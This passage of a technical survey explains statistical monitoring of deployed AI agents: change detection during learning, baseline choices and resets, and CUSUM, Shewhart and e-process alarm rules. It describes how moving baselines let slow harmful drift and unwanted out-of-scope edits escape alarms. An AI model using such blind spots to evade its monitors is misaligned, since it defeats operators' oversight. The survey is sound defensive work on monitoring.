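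As agents learned about an application, they had less left to discover. After the file store changed, lookups that revealed a piece of information for the first time fell from 2.53 to 1.14 per task, while repeat lookups rose from 0.39 to 1.08. The tasks before and after the change weren't identical, so records may not explain the whole difference.

Tool rounds rose when an application changed and had mostly fallen back by the fourth task, but the fall doesn't prove that the agents had updated their records. In 487 cases, an agent had correctly recorded information that then became outdated. On average, agents had recorded 21% of the replacements after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. More tool rounds didn't always mean more updating. GPT-5.5 used more rounds when an application changed, but its attempts to write to memory or skills fell from 1.08 to 0.97 per task. Each model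 went through each stream only once, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

### Detecting change while agents are learning

When an agent improves as its records grow, a monitor may wrongly flag its learning as a fault. Researchers have studied this in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, worked with a simulated walking robot that learns to predict how its actions will move it. If gravity suddenly doubles, its predictions get worse. But prediction error also changes during ordinary learning, so a test with a fixed threshold "false-alarms on the learning curve itself". Yang instead compared each reading with the previous 100 or so. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds their average, the detector computes

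$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 8. This is a CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which ignores small deviations and adds up larger ones.

In all three runs with doubled gravity, the detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm. It took a reading every 100 frames, so the delay was only two to ten readings. However, a moving baseline can adjust to slow deterioration as well as slow learning, so the detector may miss the deterioration. Yang's method also assumes that the agent has nearly finished learning before the change. The three runs continued from the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence about the false alarm rate.

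When several agents learn together, a change in one agent's policy alters what the others observe, even if the environment stays the same. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this problem and test three detectors on a pair of agents. A "speaker" sees the goal's colour and sends a message, which a "listener" uses to find the goal. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the reward rule or the colours. The table gives averages over three runs for each type of change.

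| What the detector tracks | Alarms before the change (rewards / colours) | Episodes from change to alarm (rewards / colours) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 0 / 0.3 | Missed in two of three runs / same |
| Smoothed rewards | 298 / 300 | 104 / 52 |
| Variability of smoothed rewards | 11 / 8 | 251 / 262 |

The detector that tracked smoothed rewards had the shortest delays, but it also raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed. A detector that went off at random that often would also raise an alarm about 67 episodes after the change, so the short delays are little evidence that this one detected it. The third detector raised a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delay of around 250 episodes is much better than chance. In these experiments, the researchers changed the task and left the agents to adapt, so the results don't show whether a detector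 could tell a changed task from a changed teammate.

### Runs that the monitor stops

If a monitor stops a run at the first unwanted edit, the run cannot contain a second. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes this kind of monitor from one that only observes. Stopping adds another way for a run to end, besides finishing the task, so it changes the data even if the agent stays the same.

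Suppose an operator has 1,000 four-hour runs, each of which can contain several unwanted edits. At first the monitor only observes, and each run has a 10% chance of an unwanted edit each hour. Later the monitor stops a run at its first unwanted edit, but the agent has become worse and the hourly chance is now 12%.

| Hour | Observing: all edits | Observing: first edits among runs with none so far | Stopping: first edits among runs still under way |
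|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| 2 | 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 106 of 880 (12%) |
| 3 | 100 | 81 of 810 (10%) | 93 of 774 (12%) |
| 4 | 100 | 73 of 729 (10%) | 81 of 681 (12%) |
| Total | 400 | 344 | 400 |

The total number of unwanted edits is 400 in both periods, so the agent seems unchanged. The last column also appears to show improvement during each run, from 120 edits in the first hour to 81 in the fourth, because fewer runs are left. Both impressions disappear if the operator divides first events by the runs in which a first event could still happen:

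$$\hat{h}_t = \frac{\text{runs whose first event is at step } t}{\text{runs under way at step } t \text{ with no earlier event}}.$$

This is the hazard, a standard quantity in the statistics of survival times. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated it from 84,540 runs of eight older models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run or keep waiting for a larger one. Their model for run $i$ is

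$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a separate level for each step and $X_i$ describes the conditions of the run. An operator could include the agent's version in $X_i$ and so compare versions at the same step. The experiment is far simpler than real agent work, but the method carries over.

Stopping runs for other reasons also lowers the total. Suppose the hazard of an unwanted edit is 5% an hour. Over four hours, 18.5% of runs would have one. If the monitor also stops 10% of runs every hour by mistake, Bouke's formula for competing hazards gives

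$$\frac{0.05}{0.15}\left[1 - (1-0.15)^4\right] = 15.9\%.$$

The agent is no safer while it runs, but it runs for less time.

Even the hazard can fall as runs go on without any run becoming safer. If half the runs have an 18% chance of an unwanted edit every hour and the other half have a 2% chance, the hazard is 10% in the first hour and 7.9% in the fourth, because by then the monitor has stopped 45% of the risky runs. The operator should therefore compare the fourth hour of these runs with the fourth hour of baseline runs that had the same stopping rule.

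A monitor that stops suspicious-looking runs removes the ones most likely to go wrong, so the hazard among the rest falls. A step limit set in advance is much less likely to have this effect. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats runs that reach a fixed limit differently from runs that end because the agent produced malformed output, which is itself a sign of failure. Hospitals face a similar problem with risk-prediction models, the subject of *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), because treating a high-risk patient may prevent the predicted event.

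Recording attempts recovers some of the lost information. Bouke writes the hazard of an out-of-scope effect as $e_t = a_t b_t$, where $a_t$ is the probability that the agent attempts one at step $t$ and $b_t$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If a new permission check blocks nine attempts in ten, unwanted edits could fall by 90% even though the agent attempts them just as often. A blocked agent may try again or give up, so the first attempt in each run is the safest to compare.

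## Setting the baseline

An agent's scores change with its surroundings and its own past actions, so the operator has to decide which past sessions to treat as normal. There are four common choices.

| Baseline | When it fits | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed past period | The work is stable, or the question is how far the agent has moved from an approved state | Alarms continue after a harmless change |
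| Moving window | Normal behaviour drifts harmlessly | Alarms stop although the score stays at its new level |
| Separate baselines for each version and task type | Each group has plenty of sessions | Small groups give false alarms, or a new version's faults become its baseline |
| Past runs weighted by similarity | Tasks vary too much for fixed groups | A few past runs carry most of the weight, or no past run is similar |

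### A fixed past period

Suppose the operator in the running example uses a 30-day baseline with an average of 14 affected sessions a day, and sets limits three standard deviations above and below that average. The alarm then goes off on any day with 26 or more affected sessions, or with 2 or fewer.

*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) recommends cleaning the baseline data first. The operator looks for unusual days and removes those with a known cause that won't recur, such as a bug in the log parser. Removing valid days just because they look odd would bias the control limits.

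A fixed baseline works badly once normal conditions change. If the number of long sessions doubles, the average rises to 23 affected sessions a day, and the alarm goes off on about 30% of days even though neither kind of session has changed. If the average instead improved to 7 and later returned to 14, the old limits would raise no alarm. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital staff, warns that limits left unchanged after an improvement can hide a later deterioration.

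### A moving window

A moving-window baseline uses only recent data, such as the last 30 days. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares it with a fixed baseline for a group of simulated agents that learn from one another.

To summarise the agents' behaviour, they used a method from Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*. The monitor regularly asks every agent the same $M$ questions. It embeds each answer as a list of numbers and averages the lists if it asks a question several times. Let $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$ be the resulting table for agent $n$ at time $t$, with one row per question. The distance between any two such tables is

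$$D = \frac{1}{M}\left\lVert \bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')} \right\rVert_F,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. A technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each agent at each time a position in a common space, so that the distances between positions match $D$ as closely as possible. Helm and colleagues repeat the process for the group as a whole. They measure how much the agents' positions differ between each pair of times, and reduce those differences to a single number $S_t$ for each time.

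Bridgeford and Helm tested the method on 99 agents, each answering as a member of the US Congress and drawing on that member's tweets. Between 2018 and 2024, answers about public health changed most around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers about sweets, used as a control, showed no such pattern. An operator could add similar control questions to reveal general drift. In simulations, the test for individual agents wrongly flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents; the intended rate was 5%. The results depend on the questions, and there is no established rule for choosing them. Because agents with memory are expected to change somewhat, Bridgeford and Helm suggest setting a baseline for their normal rate of change.

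Helm and colleagues set the limits at

$$\hat{\mu}_t \pm k\,\hat{\sigma}_t,$$

where $\hat{\mu}_t$ and $\hat{\sigma}_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over the baseline. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes.

Their simulation had five agents built on GPT-4o mini and a pool of 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing each round. Each agent began with the answers to a different share of the questions and kept its own share up to date. To learn the rest, it asked another agent five questions each round and stored the replies. Agents that favoured recent replies kept up with the changes fairly well. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so agents in this environment had to change their answers to stay correct.

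The fixed chart took its limits from rounds 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, $S_t$ drifted below the old average and the chart repeatedly raised false alarms. The moving chart recalculated its limits from the previous 200 rounds, so the limits followed the drift and $S_t$ mostly stayed inside them. This comparison comes from a single run, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it would occur.

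### How long a moving window can detect a shift

A moving window can detect a lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. Helm and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Suppose the score jumps by $\delta$ and stays there. After $d$ days, a window of $w$ days contains $d$ days from after the jump, so its average has already risen by $\delta d/w$. The remaining gap, in standard deviations, is about

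$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

When $d = w$, the gap is zero and the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had changed. Alarm rules that add up evidence over time, such as CUSUM, have the same limitation if their reference comes from the window.

In the running example, suppose the operator uses a 30-day window and the average rises from 14 to 18 affected sessions a day, which is a rise of 1.1 standard deviations. The table uses limits of three standard deviations and leaves out chance variation in the window's average.

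| Full days since the rise | Average of the window | Gap to the new level | Chance of an alarm that day, moving window | Chance of an alarm that day, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 18.0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4.3% |

Over the first 30 days, the moving window has about a 43% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 73% for the fixed baseline. By day 60, the fixed baseline's chance has reached 93%. The moving window's baseline is by then 18 a day, so any further alarms from it are ordinary false alarms, while users still find four more unwanted edits a day than before.

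How the operator calculates the standard deviation can make this worse. Halfway through, the window contains 15 days from each level. The jump between them raises the ordinary standard deviation from 3.7 to about 4.4, which widens the limits. NHS England and NHS Improvement therefore recommend estimating the spread from the differences between consecutive points, which a single jump barely affects.

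### Tolerating learning and catching slow change

Under some further assumptions, Helm and colleagues also prove that a moving baseline can miss harmful change that is slow enough. They state the trade-off as a theorem: a fixed baseline catches slow harm but raises false alarms about legitimate learning, which a moving baseline tolerates.

The proof covers the two weaknesses but not the two strengths, and it overstates one weakness. A legitimate shift just larger than $k$ standard deviations puts only about half of the readings outside the fixed alarm's limits, whereas the proof gives the probability of an alarm as approaching 1. An alarm does become almost certain over many readings.

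The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate learning and catch harmful change against every adversary. The abstract of *WATCH* (2025) describes a method that adapts to mild changes in a system's inputs but raises an alarm when the system's responses to the same inputs change. This helps when only the users' tasks have changed, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because an agent that learns also responds differently to the same inputs.

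These results may not hold for deployed agents. The simulated agents only looked up and exchanged answers, and the monitor observed only those answers, not tool calls. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain when a monitor can also observe tool calls, but leave the question open. Their proofs assume that, when nothing is wrong, the readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this is untrue even of their own simulation. They also calculated the positions using data from all rounds at once, whereas a live monitor has no data from future rounds.

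Fernandez (2026) simulated the same problem in *From Admission to Invariants*, using a scripted agent that chose among six tools. From step 50 to step 300, the share of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15%, though the agent never broke a rule. One monitor compared the agent with a frozen record of its first 50 steps, and another used a rolling reference drawn from the agent's own history.

The rolling monitor's score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end, although the agent was still drifting. The frozen monitor's score passed its alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256 and ended at 0.217. The evidence for the frozen reference is the rolling score's decline, since the two scores are on different scales and their final values can't be compared directly. In a 1,000-step version, the frozen score was still rising at the end, but Fernandez reports no rolling score for those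 runs.

The frozen monitor raised an alarm late, when safe tools had fallen to about a quarter of the total. More than half of its final score came from the average risk of the tools, which doesn't depend on the baseline. The comparison also uses only one random seed, and no language model chooses the tools.

An operator can keep both kinds of baseline. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives two measures of change, one from the previous period and one from the original baseline. If the first stays small while the second grows, the agent is drifting gradually. Neither measure shows whether the drift is harmless, so the operator has to investigate that separately.

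### Separate baselines for versions and task types

If the operator knows what has changed, it can adjust the baseline to match. When long sessions double in the running example, the operator applies the separate baseline rates for short and long sessions to the new mix. This gives an expected 23 affected sessions, so a count of 23 is normal. Hospitals similarly adjust for how ill their patients are. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the usual practice as fitting a model of each patient's risk, then monitoring results against it.

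Dividing the data too finely leads to missed changes and false alarms. Suppose the operator splits the 1,000 daily sessions into ten equal groups, each averaging 1.4 affected sessions. With limits of three standard deviations, a doubled rate in one group would set off that group's alarm on only 15% of days, whereas a doubled rate across all sessions, charted together, would set off the alarm on about two days in three. The ten charts would also raise at least one false alarm on 13% of days. When data are scarce, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* suggests grouping interactions by meaning, which assumes everything in a group is equivalent.

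A new model version needs its own baseline. *Recursive Governance* proposes that the operator suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and return the agent to service only after a validation process has produced a new one. The paper allows no exceptions for higher-risk agents. This prevents comparisons with an outdated model, but users have to do without the agent in the meantime.

The new baseline could also hide a fault in the new version. If a release raises the number of affected sessions from 14 to 28 and the operator then resets the baseline, 28 becomes normal. The operator therefore needs to compare the versions before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each test several times, recording the prompt and model versions with the results, and setting a limit for each category of risk. A model update that exceeds a limit goes to review before the operator adopts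 it. In the running example, the operator could set such a limit for out-of-scope edits and apply it to every version.

### Past runs weighted by similarity

Instead of sorting sessions into groups, the operator can give more weight to past sessions that resemble the current ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, describe each run by a list of numbers $z$ and give past run $i$ the weight

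$$w_i = \frac{\exp\{-d(z_i, z_t)/h\}}{\sum_{k}\exp\{-d(z_k, z_t)/h\}},$$

where $z_t$ describes the current run, $d$ measures the distance between runs, and $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

shows how many equally weighted runs would provide the same amount of information.

A simpler set of weights shows how reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the baseline has 800 short and 200 long sessions, but today's mix is 600 short and 400 long. Giving each short baseline session a weight of 0.75 and each long one a weight of 2 produces the right expected rate, 2.3%, but reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 800. If 90% of today's sessions were long, it would fall to 246, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 200 long sessions in the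 baseline.

A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the baseline is suitable. The weights always sum to 1, so if every past run is equally unlike the current one, all the weights are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is as high as it can be. The operator therefore also has to check how far the past runs are from the current one.

It is safer to base the description $z$ on only the user's request and the starting files, as when measuring the task mix. Opoku and Banahene also include tool calls and the final response, which is reasonable for predicting whether a run will fail. But if the agent starts making more edits, weights based on their version of $z$ will favour past runs with many edits, and the change may look normal.

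ToolChain-CRC uses the weights to decide which runs to accept and which to stop or pass to a person. The target is to keep accepted failures to at most 8% of all runs. The most realistic test used real text passages and simple scripted tools but no language model, and the tasks became harder halfway through.

| After the tasks became harder | Accepted runs that failed, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|
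| Rule based on the final answer only | 35.5% |
| Rule based on the whole run, fixed baseline | 22.9% |
| ToolChain-CRC, whole run with weighting | 5.5% |

ToolChain-CRC met the target, but it intervened in 86.4% of runs. By the paper's definition of risk, about 40% of the 13.6% it accepted still failed. In two of the simpler simulations, a fixed baseline was already well below the target and weighting made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3% in one, and 1.0% with or without weighting in the other).

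Opoku and Banahene also estimate how far the true risk might exceed the target because current runs differ from past ones. In one simulation, the median estimate after the change was 67.5 percentage points, even though the effective sample size was about 705. An estimate that large makes an 8% guarantee nearly meaningless. They advise operators in this position to intervene more often or collect new baseline runs.

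ToolChain-CRC and *From Admission to Invariants* both rely on simulations, so their numbers are weak evidence about how well either baseline would work for a deployed agent.

### When to reset the baseline, and who decides

Resetting a baseline treats the current behaviour as normal. NHS England and NHS Improvement allow it only if the data show a significant change, someone can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and the change has lasted long enough. In their example using dice rolls, recalculating the limits too soon, from only four points, gives three false signals even though the way of producing the numbers hadn't changed.

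A formula from Helm and colleagues shows why. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm with a baseline of $w$ points is

$$P\left(|t_{w-1}| > k\sqrt{\frac{w}{w+1}}\right),$$

where $t_{w-1}$ follows Student's t-distribution with $w-1$ degrees of freedom. With $k = 3$, this gives:

| Days in the baseline | Chance of a false alarm on a given day |
|---|---|
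| 4 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.3% |

Whether to recalculate the limits depends on the cause of the change as well as the amount of data. iSixSigma, a trade publication on quality control, advises against recalculating if nobody has found the cause, or if the process has got worse and someone can fix it. It recommends new limits if nobody can remove the cause. For an agent, that last rule needs a safeguard, because the new limits would stop the alarm while the harm to users continued.

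The operator in the running example could combine this advice into one procedure:

1. Look for the cause in the change log. If there isn't one, keep the baseline and continue investigating.
2. Check whether the new behaviour is acceptable, using a fixed limit that doesn't move with the baseline, such as 20 affected sessions a day. If it is not, fix or withdraw the agent.
3. If the agent has got worse but is still within the limit, fix the cause where possible and keep the old baseline.
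4. Otherwise, collect at least 30 days of data from after the change, and check that the score has settled. Use the old baseline and probe tasks in the meantime.
5. Calculate the new baseline from those days only. Keep the old one, and record the date, the reason and both averages in the change log.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether the baseline still fits recent data, and resetting it only if the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

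The person responsible for the monitor should decide whether to reset the baseline, after talking to the team that made the change. That team knows what it altered, but it may want the alarm to stop, so it shouldn't be able to reset the baseline alone. For an agent that can do serious damage, a second person who is accountable for harm to users should also approve the reset. The agent should not be able to edit the baseline or the logs behind it, and software should not reset the baseline automatically after an alarm. A moving window effectively resets the baseline a little every day, so an operator who uses one should have someone compare it with the last approved baseline regularly, for example once a month.

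## Choosing an alarm rule for a stream of sessions

Once the operator has a baseline, they need a rule for deciding when new sessions differ from it enough to raise an alarm. Three common choices are the Shewhart chart, CUSUM and the e-process. For the running example, we first assume that the baseline rate of 1.4% is exactly right and that sessions are independent.

### The Shewhart chart

The control chart used so far, with limits three standard deviations from the average, is a Shewhart chart. If $n$ sessions arrive each day and a share $p_0$ of them are normally affected, its upper limit is

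$$n p_0 + 3\sqrt{n p_0 (1 - p_0)} = 14 + 3 \times 3.7 \approx 25.$$

The alarm therefore goes off on days with 26 or more affected sessions. At the baseline rate this happens on 0.24% of days, or about once every 410 days.

After a rise to 23, the rule has a 30% chance of raising an alarm each day, so the average delay is 3.4 days. After a rise to 18, the chance is only about 4% a day and the average delay is 23 days. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, attribute this weakness to the rule's use of only the latest data point. Counts of 22, 24 and 23 on consecutive days would raise no alarm, yet at the baseline rate there is only about a 1 in 46,000 chance of three days in a row with 22 or more.

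### CUSUM

CUSUM keeps a running total of how much better a new rate $p_1$ explains the sessions than the baseline rate $p_0$ does. After session $n$ the total becomes

$$W_n = \max(0,\, W_{n-1} + \ell_n),$$

where $\ell_n$ is $\log(p_1/p_0)$ if the session was affected and $\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if it was not. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

Suppose the operator tunes the rule to a rise from 1.4% to 2.3%. Each affected session then adds $\log(0.023/0.014) = 0.496$ to the total, and each unaffected session subtracts 0.0092. A day with 23 affected sessions adds about 2.5, and a day with 14 subtracts about 2.1. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the response to a later rise.

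A simple way to choose the threshold $b$ is to use Halme and Koivunen's bound, which says that the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ observations. Matching the Shewhart chart's 410 days, or 410,000 sessions, under this bound takes $b = 12.9$, which is far more cautious than necessary. If affected sessions arrive at random at a constant rate, a numerical calculation gives the same false alarm rate with $b = 6.6$. When the rate rises to 23 affected sessions a day, the lower threshold cuts the average delay from 5.0 days to 2.4.

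The next table compares the rules at one false alarm every 410 days. The CUSUM delays are for a starting total of zero, which is the worst case.

| Average delay in days | Rise to 18 a day | Rise to 23 a day | Rise to 28 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | 23 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM tuned to 23 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM tuned to 18 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart is largest for small rises. For large rises, part of the advantage comes from updating CUSUM after every session, whereas the Shewhart chart is updated only at the end of the day.

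When sessions are independent and both rates are known, no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. But *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of one known distribution before the change and one after it "extremely oversimplified". Even small errors in the baseline change the false alarm rate. If the true average has always been 15 affected sessions a day instead of the assumed 14, false alarms come every 170 days with the Shewhart chart, every 120 days with CUSUM tuned to 23 and every 80 days with CUSUM tuned to 18. An error of this size is quite likely, because an average over 30 days has a standard error of 0.7.

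### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

If an operator runs an ordinary significance test every morning on all the sessions so far, and raises an alarm the first time the p-value is below 5%, the probability of eventually raising a false alarm is higher than 5%. The 5% applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, and each additional test is another chance to get a low p-value by luck.

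The 1978 article *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly errors add up when two treatments are equally good.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If an ordinary significance test is repeated as data accumulates, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100% with unlimited data, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes. Tests that use only a recent window have the same problem. In *Who Drifted* (2026), rolling tests raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

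Repeatedly checking an ordinary test can produce too many false positives even when the test accounts for related observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent answered two questions and nothing had any effect on the answers. The ordinary test accounted for the link between each respondent's answers, but checking it after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, produced a false positive in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. With a test designed for continuous checking, the rate stayed below 5%.

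### The e-process

Such tests are based on e-processes. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain them in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected total is at most one unit under any rule for when to stop. A large total is therefore evidence against the claim.

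In the running example, the evidence after $n$ sessions can be a product of likelihood ratios:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} L_i, \qquad L_i = \begin{cases} 0.023/0.014 = 1.64 & \text{if session } i \text{ is affected,} \\ 0.977/0.986 = 0.991 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A day with 23 affected sessions multiplies the evidence by about 12, and a day with 14 multiplies it by about 0.12. If the rate is 2.3% from the start, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.00246 per session on average, so the evidence reaches 100 after about $\log(100)/0.00246 \approx 1{,}900$ sessions, or just under two days.

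By Ville's inequality, if the rate stays at 1.4%, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the operator checks.

Intervals that remain valid under continuous checking can detect fewer effects than ordinary ones. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* also reanalysed a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while intervals valid under continuous checking excluded zero for 20.

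### Restarting the evidence

A single e-process is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 30 quiet days at 1.4%, the logarithm of the evidence is near −63. If the rate then rose to 2.3%, the evidence would take about 25 days to return to 1 and two more to reach 100.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every time point and adding them up. If the operator starts one each morning and $L_n$ is now the product of all the likelihood ratios on day $n$, the total is

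$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

In betting terms, the gambler receives one new unit each day. If nothing has changed, the expected total when the gambler stops is no more than the expected number of days played:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

Any process with this property is an e-detector. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 410, the expected time to a false alarm is at least 410 days.

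A single e-process limits the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm, while an e-detector limits *how often* false alarms occur. An e-detector may therefore well give a false alarm over a long enough period.

A rule can average 410 days to a false alarm and still often raise one early, for example if it goes off on day 1 half the time and on day 819 otherwise. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold $b$ has at most a $t/b$ chance of a false alarm within $t$ days. With a threshold of 410, this rules out the behaviour in the example, and the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 7.3%.

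Shin and colleagues also bound the average delay. For a rise to 23 a day, the bound for this e-detector is 4.4 days, longer than CUSUM's 2.4. But CUSUM's threshold of 6.6 depends on sessions being independent with a constant rate, and the e-detector's guarantee relies on weaker assumptions.

The operator also has to choose what size of change to bet on. If the true rate is 1.8%, bets tuned to 2.3% lose slightly on average. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the operator can average one tuned to 1.8% with one tuned to 2.3%. With the threshold still at 410, the average detection delay is at most 17.7 days for a rise to 1.8% and 4.7 days for a rise to 2.3%.

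An alarm rule can restart and still limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm if the gambler divides one unit among all the future starting dates instead of receiving a new unit each day. Shin and colleagues point out that later changes then take longer to detect. For an agent that will run for years, it is usually more practical to limit how often false alarms occur.

A rule that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm suits a question that needs answering once, such as whether failures have exceeded a permitted level. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested such a rule, with the limit set at 15%, on a question-answering model whose questions became harder from step 200. The model's risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or step 530 with a comparison method.

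### What the guarantee requires

Let $q_n$ be the chance that session $n$ is affected, given everything seen so far. The expected value of the next multiplier is

$$1.64\,q_n + 0.991\,(1 - q_n) = 1 + 0.652\,(q_n - 0.014).$$

This is at most 1 exactly when $q_n$ is at most 1.4%. The guarantee holds if that is true for every session, even if the sessions are dependent or the rate changes.

Shin and colleagues use this freedom to look for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Their method allows the team's chance of winning before the change to vary with form and injuries and to depend on earlier games, as long as it never exceeds 49%.

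An average rate of 1.4% is not enough to choose an alarm rule, because affected sessions may be concentrated among a few users. Suppose 10% of users have an affected-session rate of 9.5% and the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 1.4%, but after a user has one affected session, their next session has a 6.6% chance of being affected.

If each user has 30 sessions, the expected evidence grows by a factor of 1.22 with each user, even though nothing has changed. When the operator checks after each user's sessions, the limit on the chance of the evidence ever reaching 100 rises from 1% to about 18%. Clustering of sessions by user also causes extra false alarms with the Shewhart chart and CUSUM, because the design effect here is about 2.5.

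One remedy is to place one bet per user. If $\bar{x}$ is the share of a user's sessions that are affected, the multiplier becomes $1 + \lambda(\bar{x} - 0.014)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. This works if one user's results don't help predict another's. It also requires counting each user only once, because a returning user's history would make their next result predictable.

A drifting task mix also breaks the condition. When the share of long sessions doubles in the running example, $q_n$ averages 2.3% and the evidence reaches 100 in about two days, even though the agent handles each kind of task as before. Using separate baseline rates for short and long sessions fixes this here too. If the rule tests for the same proportional rise in both rates, an affected session still multiplies the evidence by 1.64, but an unaffected one multiplies it by 0.997 if short and 0.966 if long.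 The expected multiplier is then 1 for any mix if neither rate has changed.

The baseline rate is also only an estimate. If the true rate is 1.5% and the operator uses 1.4%, the expected evidence almost doubles every day. Thirty days of data give a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, so a cautious operator could bet against 1.54%, two standard errors above the estimate. If the true rate were 2.3% from the start, the evidence against 1.54% would take 2.8 days instead of 1.9 to reach 100.

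### Learning what to look for

All these rules require the operator to choose a score in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns from the stream what to look for.

Before each new item arrives, the software estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish earlier items from later ones. The classifier gives the new item a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The software compares this with $c_t$, the classifier's average score on a calibration set of items from before any change, and updates the evidence:

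$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,\bigl[1 + 0.5\,(s_t - c_t)\bigr].$$

For example, if the new item scores 0.8 and the calibration average is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.15. The classifier may depend on past items in any way, but not on the new item or the calibration set. Otherwise the software could use those data to pick a winning bet.

One version of the software classifies items by their embeddings. Another has a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose and answer yes/no questions about the items. An ensemble averages the two detectors. Zhou and colleagues used calibration sets of 30 items to compare all three with monitors whose measures were fixed in advance.

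| Stream | What changed | Fastest adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Yes/no questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| AI drafts of clinical notes, with doctors' edits | The vendor updated its model | Ensemble and embeddings |

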